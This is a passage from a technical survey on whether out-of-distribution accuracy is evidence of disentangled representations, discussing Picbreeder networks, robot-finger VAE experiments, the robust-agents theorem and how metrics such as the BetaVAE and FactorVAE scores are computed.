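Last-layer retraining is one remedy for the poor results in the lower rows. The researcher freezes the whole network except its final linear layer, and refits that layer on data where the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) claims in its title that this method is enough. In the example, refitting at a site with no correlation reduces the weight on brightness to zero and raises accuracy there from 62% to 75%. The encoder has not changed, and its second code still gives the brightness exactly.

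When a method trains the encoder and the readout together, either could be responsible for its OOD accuracy. To find out which, a researcher can freeze the new encoder and the baseline encoder and refit the same type of readout on both, using the same data. If the gap in OOD accuracy closes, the improvement came from the readout. If the gap remains, the new encoder makes the label easier to read, but it could still be an encoder like B.

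### New environments that are easy for the wrong reason

In the top row of the table, size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, and the readout that relies on brightness beats the more principled one by 11 points. A readout using brightness alone, with no information about the animal, would score about 86% there. The site may have a different camera angle, plants and background, so it counts as a new environment by any ordinary standard, but relying on brightness still improves accuracy there, even though the benchmark is supposed to expose that shortcut. In this example, relying on brightness reduces accuracy only when the correlation falls below about 0.52.

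Benchmark designers can check for this if they have recorded the environment factor. They train a predictor to infer the label from that factor alone, using the training environments, and then apply it in the test environment. If the predictor is still accurate there, high accuracy on the benchmark is not evidence that a model has stopped using the factor.

Overlap with the training data is a different problem, and it has become harder to rule out now that many encoders start from huge collections of web images. Those collections may already include pictures like the ones from the ecologists' new site. Suppose the web images covered brightness from −5 to 5, and the model learned ten separate rules for recognising large animals, one for each unit of brightness. At the site with a mean brightness of 3, about 98% of pictures fall within the covered range, so the model scores 99% even if it guesses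 on the rest. At a site with a mean of 6, only 16% do, and accuracy drops to 58%. The first result would look like evidence that the model represents size independently of brightness, even though its rules for recognising large animals depend on brightness.

Tuning can also produce a gain by itself. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them on 500 pictures from the test environment. The standard error is about 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the best version will score about 74% on average, while a baseline with the same true accuracy that is run once will average 70%. Versions tested on the same pictures tend to share some mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but papers report margins of about four points as progress. Teams can avoid this problem by choosing all settings before they look at the test environment and by giving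 the baseline the same number of attempts.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small image-drawing networks whose outputs are practically identical and found very different internals. This makes it seem doubtful that a hard enough test would reveal how a representation is organised, a possibility that the earlier cases leave open.

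Half of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind them to make the next generation. Each network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The image therefore shows the network's response to every input in its range.

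Kumar and colleagues rewrote the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple as standard layered networks that perform the same computation, because gradient descent got stuck on the original irregular wiring. They then trained each layered architecture from random weights to reproduce its image, and after 100,000 steps of gradient descent the copies were effectively perfect.

Hidden neurons in these networks also respond to pixel positions, so each neuron's activity can be drawn as an image. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the symmetry appears only in the output, and the earlier layers contain irregular, high-frequency patterns. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms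 produce what should be one regularity, such as the symmetry between the two halves of a face, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

The researchers changed one weight at a time and redrew the image to see the effect. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the Picbreeder apple, one weight swings only the stem. In the copies, changing a weight distorts the whole picture, and a weight that alters the size of the apple also alters its stem. The researchers chose the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best and released every sweep online, which addresses the problem of hand-picked pictures better than most papers do.

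Encoder B looks entangled only because its two codes lie along the wrong axes, and a rotation turns it into A. Kumar and colleagues checked in two ways whether the copied skull might also be well organised, but along axes that don't line up with its neurons. They redrew each layer along its principal components, which made the copy look slightly more orderly but nowhere near as orderly as the Picbreeder network. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that favours no particular set of axes. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the copy still lost its structure. These results suggest that the copy's problem is not just its choice of axes, although the researchers concede that they couldn't try every rotation. The copies also stayed disorganised when the researchers replaced Picbreeder's mixture of activation functions with ReLU, a more conventional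 one.

### Follow-ups from 2026

The two skulls may be indistinguishable from outside, but their internal differences could still matter when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who both also worked on the original paper, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*.

Lehman and Stanley's simplest case is the function |*x*|. A network built by hand can compute it as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), which is correct for every number and captures the symmetry. Networks trained on examples learn the function within the training range but don't extend it systematically beyond that range. The researchers retrained both kinds of network on positive *x* only, gradually changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, and after 20 such cycles measured the error on negative *x*. The networks built by hand forgot much less. The Picbreeder networks also forgot less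 than trained copies when the researchers retrained them on part of an image, such as the region around the skull's mouth as it opened.

The hand-built network's advantage depended on the new target. It forgot more than the trained networks when learning a saw-tooth wave, and every network forgot a lot when the target was a skull with an X painted on one side. Jumping directly to the new slope also damaged the hand-built network, while five or more intermediate steps kept it largely intact. So a well-organised representation helps with changes that fit its organisation, and an OOD test that happens to use such a change will make the representation look better than it would under other changes.

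In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, deliberately changed how a network organises its hidden activity. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs data, on that activity and rewarded the network for making it easy to compress. On the butterfly, this gave much more regular hidden patterns with a nearly identical output. They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where networks typically memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the extra objective and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run reached 99% accuracy on held-out problems in about one-twelfth as many transformer training steps as with weight decay alone. Sheppard and colleagues take success on the held-out problems as strong evidence of a good representation. That is close to the inference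 this section questions, but the butterfly result doesn't depend on it because the hidden patterns can be inspected directly.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can reach partly organised solutions if the network has the right depth and wiring. This complicates the idea that gradient descent is the cause of poor organisation. Their pruning method removes neurons that closely duplicate others in the same layer. In one case it cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods did not produce such patterns at the same network size. The best depth varied from image to image, and organisation declined in both shallower and deeper networks.

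Their score is the fraction of nonzero weights that can be changed slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. A weight that hardly affects the picture would also count, so the score may partly measure robustness instead of organisation. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the score is imperfect, and they check it against drawings of the neurons.

Open-ended search doesn't guarantee a well-organised representation either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of human users. The resulting skull's internals were less fractured than those of the copy trained by gradient descent, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the mouth or eyes.

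### From a skull to a large model

The three small pictures establish that models can behave identically over a whole range of inputs and still have very different internals. This holds regardless of size, so even for a model trained on much of the internet, we cannot infer how its representation is organised from its accuracy. The pictures do not establish how often large models are fractured.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that each of their networks learned only a single image. They suggest repeating the experiment with two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether more examples lead a network towards a unified solution. They also note that transformers share weights in ways that simple networks do not, which might help or hurt, and that gradient descent need not always produce fractured representations.

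The evidence offered for large models is mainly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o (since superseded) could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

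These failures are suggestive, but three attempts per prompt is a small sample, and each failure has other possible causes. For example, a sentence with arbitrary words swapped in is ungrammatical, and language models have a strong tendency to produce likely text. As with the skull, the repair in GPT-4 is ambiguous, because the model may have learned one procedure for adding or enough separate procedures to cover the cases people try. Studies of models' internals are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite studies which found that a model trained on the board game Othello tracks the board with many narrow rules, and that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

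By contrast, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers save space by representing independent parts of the world separately. Three parts with four states each have 64 joint states. A table of joint probabilities needs a number for each joint state, but separate beliefs about each part need only three numbers per part, nine in all. The paper argues that each part has its own orthogonal subspace, a set of directions at right angles to those used for the other parts. This is a weaker property than modularity. Encoder B has it, since size lies along one diagonal of its codes and brightness along the other. A transformer could be factored in this sense and still have every factor in every code.

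### Separated in training, wrong in the field

Low out-of-distribution accuracy also does not show that a representation is poorly separated. A well-separated representation can still lead to low accuracy in a new environment, either because the readout uses the wrong code or because the encoder fails there.

The noisy encoder above is an example of the first kind. It keeps size and brightness in different codes, but the readout fitted at the training sites gets only 62% when the two factors are uncorrelated and 36% when the correlation reverses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same point with a map of Toronto. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even though the same map reliably guides a person who lines it up correctly. Yetman concludes that success is the wrong criterion for whether a system has a representation,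 because success also depends on the procedure that uses the representation.

For the second kind, imagine a version of encoder A whose camera overexposes. It outputs (*s*, *e*) when the brightness is between −2.5 and 2.5, but outside that range the picture is washed out and the first code is random. At the original sites this affects about 1% of pictures, so accuracy is 99% and the encoder would score as well separated on almost any measurement. At the site with a mean brightness of 3, the camera overexposes 69% of pictures, and accuracy falls to about 65%.

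Norman and Meir found a real example in their autoencoder VIAE, which has one block for content and another for the environment. They trained it on handwritten digits that were red in one environment and green in the other. On test digits in those two colours, a linear readout of the environment block identified the colour every time, while a readout of the content block did so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By ordinary standards the separation was good, although the environment block also contained some information about the digit.

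Norman and Meir then gave the model blue digits and asked it to redraw them in a training colour. It failed because the blue channel was zero in every training picture. The first-layer weights attached to that channel therefore received no gradient from the training objective, so the training data did not determine how they would respond to a blue digit. The same method worked reasonably well on a second data set, where each environment had a white square in a different corner of the picture and the test environments used new corners. Norman and Meir show these results as pictures and give no accuracy for the new environments, so the size of the failure is unclear.

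Low out-of-distribution accuracy is weak evidence against disentanglement, because the failure could come from poor separation of the factors, gaps in the training data's coverage or the readout.

### The theorem about robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a serious argument that robustness reveals more than this. It proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, a description of which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The result holds "regardless of how the agent is trained or the details of its architecture". If it applied to a classifier with high OOD accuracy, we could infer a good deal about what the classifier has learned.

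The theorem measures performance by regret, the difference between the agent's payoff and that of the best possible policy. An agent with zero regret must have the exact causal model, and one with low regret must have an approximation that improves as the regret shrinks. The changes to the environment must include interventions on each relevant variable and mixtures of these interventions in any proportion. The agent may use a different policy for each change. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision does not alter the other variables that determine its payoff, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

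Decisions can reveal knowledge. Suppose a ranger gains a point for sending out a patrol if poachers are present and loses a point if they are not, so the best policy is to send one whenever the probability of poachers exceeds 50%. The probability is 20% in dry weather, but we don't know what probability, *p*, the ranger assigns to poachers in wet weather. To find out, we present forecasts with a rising chance *q* of rain, and the ranger starts sending patrols when *q* reaches 60%. At that point 0.6*p* + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, so *p* must be 70%. A ranger with small but nonzero regret might switch anywhere between 58% and 62%, which would place *p* between about 68% and 72%.

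The argument is sound within its limited scope, and related results extend it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many different goals. But it also proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without learning how its actions change the world. An image classifier, which is scored on each image separately, looks more like that agent than like one with long-term plans.

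The theorem is not enough to show that a representation is disentangled, for three reasons. First, its conditions may not hold. If environments differ only in the distribution of size and brightness, then "call the animal large when *s* is positive" is the best rule in every environment. Encoder C follows this rule with zero regret but encodes nothing about brightness. Species recognition is often like this, at least when the pictures are clear enough to identify the species without the surroundings.

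Another is the number of environments. Suppose we had tested the ranger with only two forecasts and saw the correct decision both times, no patrol at a 25% chance of rain and a patrol at 75%. The ranger would have a perfect score, but we would know only that *p* lies between 60% and 100%. PACS, with its four domains, is much closer to this test than to the fine-grained family of changes in the theorem. Norman and Meir cite theoretical work by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski on a related problem, which found that a well-known method of learning invariant predictors may need impractically many training environments to guarantee success in new ones.

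The last gap would remain even if every condition held and researchers could test as many environments as they liked. The theorem lets them recover a causal model from an agent's decisions, but not find where in the network that knowledge sits. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention. The environmental changes used in the theorem could expose some of these differences. But A and B, each with its own readout, make the same decision for every picture, however someone intervenes on size or brightness.

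## Experiments on whether disentanglement scores predict out-of-distribution accuracy

Out-of-distribution accuracy could still be a useful proxy for disentanglement if the two are usually correlated. Encoder B shows that a mixed representation can be perfectly accurate at a new site, but if training rarely produces such encoders, high accuracy would be decent evidence of separation.

Researchers train many encoders, score each one for disentanglement and measure how accurate a readout is when conditions change. They then calculate the correlation between score and accuracy across encoders, often as Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. The usual scores are DCI and MIG, which compare individual codes with recorded values of the factors and are high when codes and factors match one to one.

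### A robot finger and a coloured cube

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, built a data set of images of a robot finger that moves a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The million simulated images vary in seven factors: the angles of the finger's three joints, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The factors are not fully independent, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The data set also includes 1,809 photographs of the real robot, labelled with the same seven factors.

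The researchers trained 1,080 variational autoencoders, each with 10, 25 or 50 codes, on the simulated pictures. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder with an added penalty that pushes the codes towards independent normal variables. Half the models learned from single pictures, and the other half from pairs that differed in exactly one factor. Training on pairs is a form of weak supervision in which the model must infer which codes the two pictures share.

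The results fit the theorem that A and B are indistinguishable from pictures alone. Among the weakly supervised models, 29% had a DCI score above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. None of the unsupervised models learned a disentangled representation, according to Dittadi's doctoral thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), which looks back on this experiment.

A correlation study needs a range of scores as wide as this one. However, the best-separated encoders were all trained on pairs, so a correlation across all 1,080 models may partly reflect another effect of that training.

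### New to the readout, or new to the encoder as well

Suppose an encoder is trained on pictures of red and blue cubes, and a readout is then trained to find the cube using only the encoder's codes for red ones. Dittadi and colleagues call a test on blue cubes, which the encoder was trained on but the readout was not, OOD1. They call a test on green cubes, which neither was trained on, OOD2. In OOD1, the codes for blue cubes should be as good as those for red ones, so the test shows whether the readout generalizes. In OOD2, the encoder itself can fail, and then even an ideal readout may be unable to find the cube.

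The same distinction applies to camera traps. Suppose an ecologist fits a readout on summer pictures and tests it on winter ones. The test is OOD1 if the encoder's training pictures included winter, and OOD2 if they didn't. When a domain generalization paper reports a single accuracy for a new environment, readers often can't tell which of these was measured, especially if the encoder was pretrained on a large collection of web images.

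The researchers trained the encoders on eight of the twelve cube colours. For OOD1, they trained readouts on one of these colours and tested them on the other seven, or trained on four and tested on the other four. For OOD2, they trained readouts on all eight colours and tested them either on simulated cubes in the four remaining colours or on the photographs. They trained each readout on about 10,000 pictures to predict one factor other than colour. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true values, with each factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

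In every OOD1 test, encoders with higher disentanglement scores tended to have lower errors. The correlation was strong when the readouts were gradient-boosted trees and mild when they were small neural networks, which seemed to benefit only when disentanglement was very high. In OOD2, the correlation for tree readouts was weaker but still noticeable for the new simulated colours. The researchers describe it as "minor at best" on the photographs.

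The paper's abstract nevertheless calls disentanglement "a good predictor" of out-of-distribution performance. This is fair for trees in OOD1 but too broad for the other results. In the thesis, Dittadi writes more carefully that the effect is "not as straightforward as typically assumed".

### Why trees benefit more than neural networks

Encoders A and B show how the choice of readout can produce this difference. Suppose a readout has to estimate body size, *s*, and all its training pictures have average brightness, so *e* is 0. Encoder A's second code is then always 0, and the readout can only use the first code, which gives the right size at any brightness.

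With encoder B, both codes equal *s*/√2 in the training pictures, so any readout whose two weights add up to √2 fits those pictures perfectly. These readouts give different answers when the brightness changes. If *e* rises to 1, a readout that uses only the first code overestimates *s* by 1, a full standard deviation, for every animal, and one that uses only the second code underestimates it by the same amount. Only equal weights still give the right answer, because they cancel the brightness.

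A decision tree splits on one code at a time, and nothing in these training pictures would make it use both codes equally. A linear readout fitted to keep the sum of squared weights small does use them equally, because two equal weights give a sum of 1 and a single weight of √2 gives 2. So B does badly with a typical tree and perfectly with this linear readout. Real encoders mix factors in more complicated ways, and keeping the weights small then doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a neural network can often still undo the mixing.

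Dittadi and colleagues give much the same explanation: trees are biased towards individual codes, while a neural network with enough data and capacity can disentangle the codes itself. They also suggest why neural readouts still gained from perfect disentanglement. If a factor depends on a single code, training easily finds the solution that ignores all the others, including those that will take unfamiliar values at test time. With less well-separated encoders, training only sometimes found an equally good solution, so the neural readouts' errors varied a lot.

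Disentanglement scores correlate most strongly with accuracy when the classifier is tree-based, but most image classifiers end in a linear layer or a small neural network. This makes it harder to infer disentanglement from their accuracy.

### Encoders outside their training data

The correlation fades in OOD2 because the encoder no longer separates the factors as it did when the researchers scored it. Dittadi shows reconstructions by a model that separated all the factors perfectly on its training colours. When the cube had an unfamiliar colour, the model often got its rotation wrong, even though the rotations were not new. This happened especially with colours such as yellow that were not close to any training colour. In effect, the code for rotation no longer depended on rotation alone, so the model was no longer disentangled on these pictures. Dittadi reports that encoders failed in this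 way regardless of how well they had separated the factors in training.

A disentanglement score therefore describes an encoder on a particular set of pictures. There is little reason to expect a score computed on familiar colours to predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In a more recent example, Norman and Meir's 2025 autoencoder separated colour from digit fairly well on red and green digits but could not handle blue ones.

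Adding noise to the training pictures improved OOD2 accuracy much more than disentanglement did. Dittadi and colleagues trained half of the 1,080 models on noisy pictures and found that this made their readouts significantly more accurate in OOD2 but made no difference in OOD1. For models trained with noise, the average error in the cube's position on real photographs was below 5% of its range along each axis. Noise makes an encoder less sensitive to small changes in its input, which is different from giving each factor its own code. Someone who saw only the accuracy on photographs could easily attribute to disentanglement an improvement that came from noise.

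Some of the noise was large soft blotches that the researchers designed, by looking at images, to resemble the uneven lighting of the real robot. The result on photographs therefore benefits from some knowledge of the test environment. That knowledge can't fully explain why noise helped, because noise also helped with new colours in the simulator, where the lighting was the same as in training.

### Robots that act on the representation

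In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used the same robot to test whether disentanglement helps with tasks closer to a real application than predicting a cube's position. They trained 240 encoders, half of them with weak supervision, and then froze them. Using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, they trained 11,520 control policies that took the codes as input. Some policies had to reach the cube with the finger, and others had to push it to a target.

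The researchers trained the policies on four cube colours. They then tested them on four colours that had appeared only in the encoder's training data (OOD1) and on four that had appeared in neither the encoder's nor the policies' training data (OOD2). They also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some of the policies on the real robot.

Many policies performed surprisingly well. With the sphere in familiar colours, every tested policy got within 5 cm of it on average. On the real robot, about 80% of 50 selected policies placed the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube, despite being trained only in simulation. Disentanglement does not seem to explain this success. Reward correlated only weakly with some of the disentanglement scores in OOD1, and with none of them in OOD2.

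A possible reason is that the policies were neural networks, which can undo mixing themselves. To make them behave more like trees, the researchers repeated the experiment with L1 regularization on the first layer, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so encourages a network to rely on few inputs. This generally improved performance with new colours, but there was still no clear link between performance and disentanglement. Disentanglement may also have mattered less in this task because the policies received the joint angles directly from the robot, so the codes only had to supply information about the cube.

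### Holding informativeness fixed

Even the weak OOD1 correlation may have little to do with how the codes are organised. Encoders with high disentanglement scores also tend to be more informative, so a readout can recover the factors more accurately from their codes under ordinary conditions. In the robot data, for example, a model whose penalty is too strong may fail to encode the cube's rotation, which changes few pixels. Dittadi notes that weakly supervised models that fell short of full disentanglement typically did so in this way. Such a model has a lower disentanglement score and does worse on any task that needs the rotation, but it does worse because the information is missing.

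Träuble and colleagues tested this by comparing encoders that were about equally informative. They measured informativeness as a small neural network's accuracy at predicting the factors on pictures from its training distribution. For each encoder, they predicted the reward from the five encoders closest to it in informativeness, then subtracted this prediction from the actual reward. The difference shows whether the policies did better or worse than expected from the encoder's informativeness. If the arrangement of the codes matters independently of informativeness, this difference should still correlate with disentanglement.

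The table gives the rank correlations for fully trained reaching policies without the L1 penalty. SAP and Modularity are other scores that compare codes with factors.

| Score | Reward in OOD1 | Reward in OOD1, informativeness held fixed | Reward in OOD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

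The correlation with DCI disappears when informativeness is held fixed. The correlations with MIG and SAP fall to about 0.1, which is probably not meaningful, because the adjustment is imperfect and leaves a correlation of 0.09 with informativeness itself.

Unlike the other scores, Modularity has a negative correlation that remains after the adjustment. A problem with the score is a more likely explanation than well-separated codes making the policies worse. Dittadi and colleagues had already found that Modularity and SAP failed to capture disentanglement on these pictures, while DCI and MIG matched what the researchers saw when they changed one code at a time.

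The adjustment may remove too much. If separating the factors makes them easier for a small network to read, then disentanglement helps partly by raising informativeness, and holding informativeness fixed hides this benefit. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers did not vary the two independently. This matters mainly to someone deciding how to train an encoder. Inferring disentanglement from accuracy would still be unreliable, because a high reward could mean only that the encoder kept more information, as B does.

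The accuracy of a simple readout under the same kind of change was a much better predictor of reward in OOD2. Träuble and colleagues trained small networks to predict the factors, tested them on colours new to the encoder, and found a rank correlation of 0.80 between this accuracy and the reward with such colours. The test needs only a modest number of labelled pictures, and training a readout takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a robust encoder by measuring robustness on an easier task, and they give disentanglement no role in the choice.

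### Unseen values and unseen combinations

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested more severe changes than a new cube colour in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including four disentanglement methods, ordinary supervised networks and networks first trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The four data sets showed simple flat shapes, coloured solids in a room, real objects on a robot arm, and artificial faces that varied in age, hair colour and smile.

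The models had to predict the values of the factors. For each data set, the researchers held back about 70% of the pictures in one of four ways:

- The random split held back pictures at random and served as the baseline.
- The composition split held back certain combinations, so a model might train on small hearts and large squares and then face large hearts and small squares.
- The interpolation split left gaps within the range of a factor, such as medium sizes.
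- The extrapolation split left out one end of the range, such as the largest sizes.

The experiments measured performance by *R*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the factor's variance. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the factor's average scores 0.

No approach succeeded on all the changed splits. When a factor went beyond its training range, the models usually predicted a value inside the range, closer to the training average than the true value was. The disentanglement methods did no better than the others, and overall did worse than ordinary supervised networks. Among the disentanglement models, DCI correlated with *R*² (Pearson 0.63, Spearman 0.67), which looks much more encouraging than the results with the robot.

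Schott and colleagues report that these correlations varied by data set and split, and that the correlation for new combinations of the coloured solids was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The overall figures seem to combine the data sets, in which case the correlation could arise partly because easier data sets produce both higher DCI and higher accuracy. The researchers also computed DCI on representations of both the training and test pictures. If an encoder breaks down on large shapes, its DCI and its accuracy on them will probably fall together. That makes the correlation stronger, but it gives less reason to think that a DCI score measured before deployment would have predicted the failure.

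Many models also handled new combinations and interpolated values well on the coloured solids, but probably for a reason other than disentanglement. The researchers suggest that the models did well because the floor, the walls and the object are always in roughly the same place, so a network can get the colour of the wall from one fixed spot. On the robot arm, where the network first has to locate the object, the models did much worse. An author who tested only on the coloured solids might conclude that a method had learned to separate the factors, even if the layout of the pictures had simply made the task easy.

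When a single factor took an unfamiliar value, the models usually still predicted the other factors about as well as on the random split, though with more variation. Schott and colleagues call this behaviour modular. They use the term for the model's predictions rather than its codes, and B would behave the same way with the right readout. This result seems to conflict with Dittadi's finding that a new colour often spoiled the estimate of the cube's rotation. Both findings may well be right, because the data sets and models differ and rotation was one of the hardest factors for the robot models to capture.

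Montero and others had run related tests in 2021 on the flat shapes and the coloured solids. According to Schott and colleagues, Montero's group studied unsupervised disentanglement models and mainly tested how well they could reconstruct pictures with unseen values or combinations of factors. That group also found limited generalization. A reconstruction failure could come from the decoder, the part of the model that turns codes back into a picture, even if the encoder had found the right factors. Schott and colleagues concentrated on the encoder and included methods with identifiability guarantees. These guarantees hold only for the training distribution, and the models failed outside it.

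### A perfect encoder

To check whether the readout caused these failures, Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder with an oracle that gave the readout the true factor values, with the signs reversed in some runs. The readout then only had to learn to copy its inputs or flip their signs. They trained it on the same restricted ranges and combinations as before, and its *R*² on the test data was at least 0.996 in every split.

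The readout could therefore extrapolate well, as long as the encoder produced correct codes for unfamiliar pictures. At least for codes as simple as these, the readout was not what limited out-of-distribution accuracy.

This does not prove that disentangled representations generalize. The oracle is disentangled on the test pictures by construction, while a trained encoder has to disentangle pictures it wasn't trained on. The poor results of the disentanglement methods show how hard that is. The oracle also doesn't cover weaker forms of identification, in which each code may be a curved function of its factor. A readout would then have to extrapolate the curve beyond its training range, and it might well fail even if the encoder didn't.

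### How much accuracy tells us about disentanglement

The results of the robot experiments and the tests by Schott and colleagues are reasonably consistent. Disentanglement is associated with better out-of-distribution accuracy when the encoder's inputs resemble its training data and the readout uses one code at a time. The link is weaker for neural readouts, and in the reinforcement-learning experiment it disappeared when encoders were equally informative. When the encoder's inputs differ from its training data, its robustness matters more than how well it separated the factors in training.

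Even a correlation of 0.63 would be modest evidence about a single encoder. If DCI and accuracy followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the more accurate of two randomly chosen encoders would also be the more disentangled one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the correlation of 0.12 that Träuble and colleagues found between DCI and reward in OOD1, the figure would be about 54%. An author who proposes a new method has also usually changed the training objective, the augmentations and the settings, so their encoder is not a random draw from a population like the ones in these studies.

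It is also uncertain how far these correlations apply to current models. The robot encoders had about 16 million parameters, including their decoders, and learned from small simulated pictures. Schott and colleagues tested larger networks trained on ImageNet but computed DCI only for the four disentanglement methods. An encoder trained on a very wide range of pictures will more often receive inputs similar to its training data, and disentanglement helped most with such inputs in the robot study. However, such an encoder usually feeds a linear or neural readout, for which the benefit was small. The benefit may also depend on the kind of change. In 2026, Lehman and Stanley found that small, well-organised networks kept their advantage only for changes that suited their organisation.

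In all three studies, the researchers needed to know the true factors to measure either disentanglement or out-of-distribution accuracy. Anyone with records of those factors can score the codes for disentanglement directly and does not need to infer it from accuracy.

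## How the explicit disentanglement metrics are computed

Most disentanglement metrics start from a table with one row for each code and one column for each factor. Each cell measures how closely its code and factor are related, and the metric reduces the table to a single number. For encoder A, which outputs size *s* and brightness *e*, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For encoder B, which outputs their sum and difference divided by √2, all four cells are equal. For encoder C, which outputs only *s*, the table has a single row, with a zero in the brightness column.

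*Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) separates metrics that build a table of how strongly each code relates to each factor from metrics that fix or vary a factor and measure how the codes respond. Carbonneau and colleagues divide the first group by whether the table's entries come from models trained to predict the factors from the codes or from mutual information. Papers on identifiability mostly use correlations and linear regression.

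Computing these metrics for a camera trap requires a sample of pictures labelled with the size of each animal and the brightness of each scene. The scores below assume independent, normally distributed factors, noiseless codes and plenty of data. Some of the metrics can be badly wrong under other conditions, such as when the factors are correlated.

### Holding one factor fixed

If two pictures show animals of the same size, a code that holds only size should have the same value for both. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, built a metric on this idea, now usually called the BetaVAE score. It works as follows:

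1. Choose a factor at random, for example size.
2. Draw a batch of picture pairs. The two pictures in a pair share the same size, but all their other factors vary at random.
3. For each pair, take the absolute difference between the two pictures in every code.
4. Average these differences over the batch. The averages form one training example, and its label is the name of the chosen factor.
5. Repeat this many times and train a linear classifier to name the chosen factor from the averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

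Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because it cannot do any nonlinear disentangling of its own.

Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution differ by 1.13 on average. With encoder A, the average differences are therefore about (0, 1.13) when the pairs share size and (1.13, 0) when they share brightness, so the classifier is always right. With encoder B, pairs that share size differ only in brightness, which changes both codes by the same amount, so the average differences are about (0.80, 0.80). Pairs that share brightness give the same averages, so the classifier can only guess, and B scores 50%.

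Encoder C scores 100%. Its only code doesn't differ when the pairs share size, and differs by 1.13 when they share brightness. The classifier can therefore identify brightness by elimination, although C contains no information about it. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) points out that this happens whenever an encoder has disentangled all but one of the factors. It gives the example of a model of simple two-dimensional shapes that captures horizontal position, vertical position and scale but ignores orientation, and still scores 100% when the shape factor is left out of the test.

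Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses groups of pictures that share one value of a chosen factor. It divides each code by its standard deviation over the whole data set, computes the variance of each code within each group, and keeps only the index of the code with the lowest variance. A majority vote then links each index to the factor that most often produced it. The score is the accuracy of this rule, which has no training settings to tune.

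Encoder A again scores 100%. Encoder C has only one code, which always has the lowest variance, so the rule predicts the same factor every time and is right half the time. With encoder B, both codes have a variance of ½ whichever factor is fixed, so the rule does no better than chance and also scores 50%. Carbonneau and colleagues note that accuracy can be rescaled so that guessing scores near 0.

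However, both scores detect the mixing in B only because it is exactly even. A milder mix could have the codes 0.87*s* + 0.5*e* and 0.5*s* − 0.87*e*. When size is fixed, the first code always varies less than the second, because brightness has a smaller weight in it. When brightness is fixed, the first code always varies more. Either classifier can therefore identify the fixed factor every time, so the milder mix scores 100%, although a quarter of each code's variance comes from the "wrong" factor.

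Both metrics also need many pictures that share one factor while the others vary. Such pictures are easy to generate with a simulator but not to collect with a camera trap. The interventional robustness score belongs to the same family but measures how much the codes change when other factors change.

### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Most software estimates it by sorting the values of a factor *v* and a code *z* into bins and computing

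*I*(*v*, *z*) = Σᵢⱼ *P*(*i*,*j*) log₂ [*P*(*i*,*j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))]

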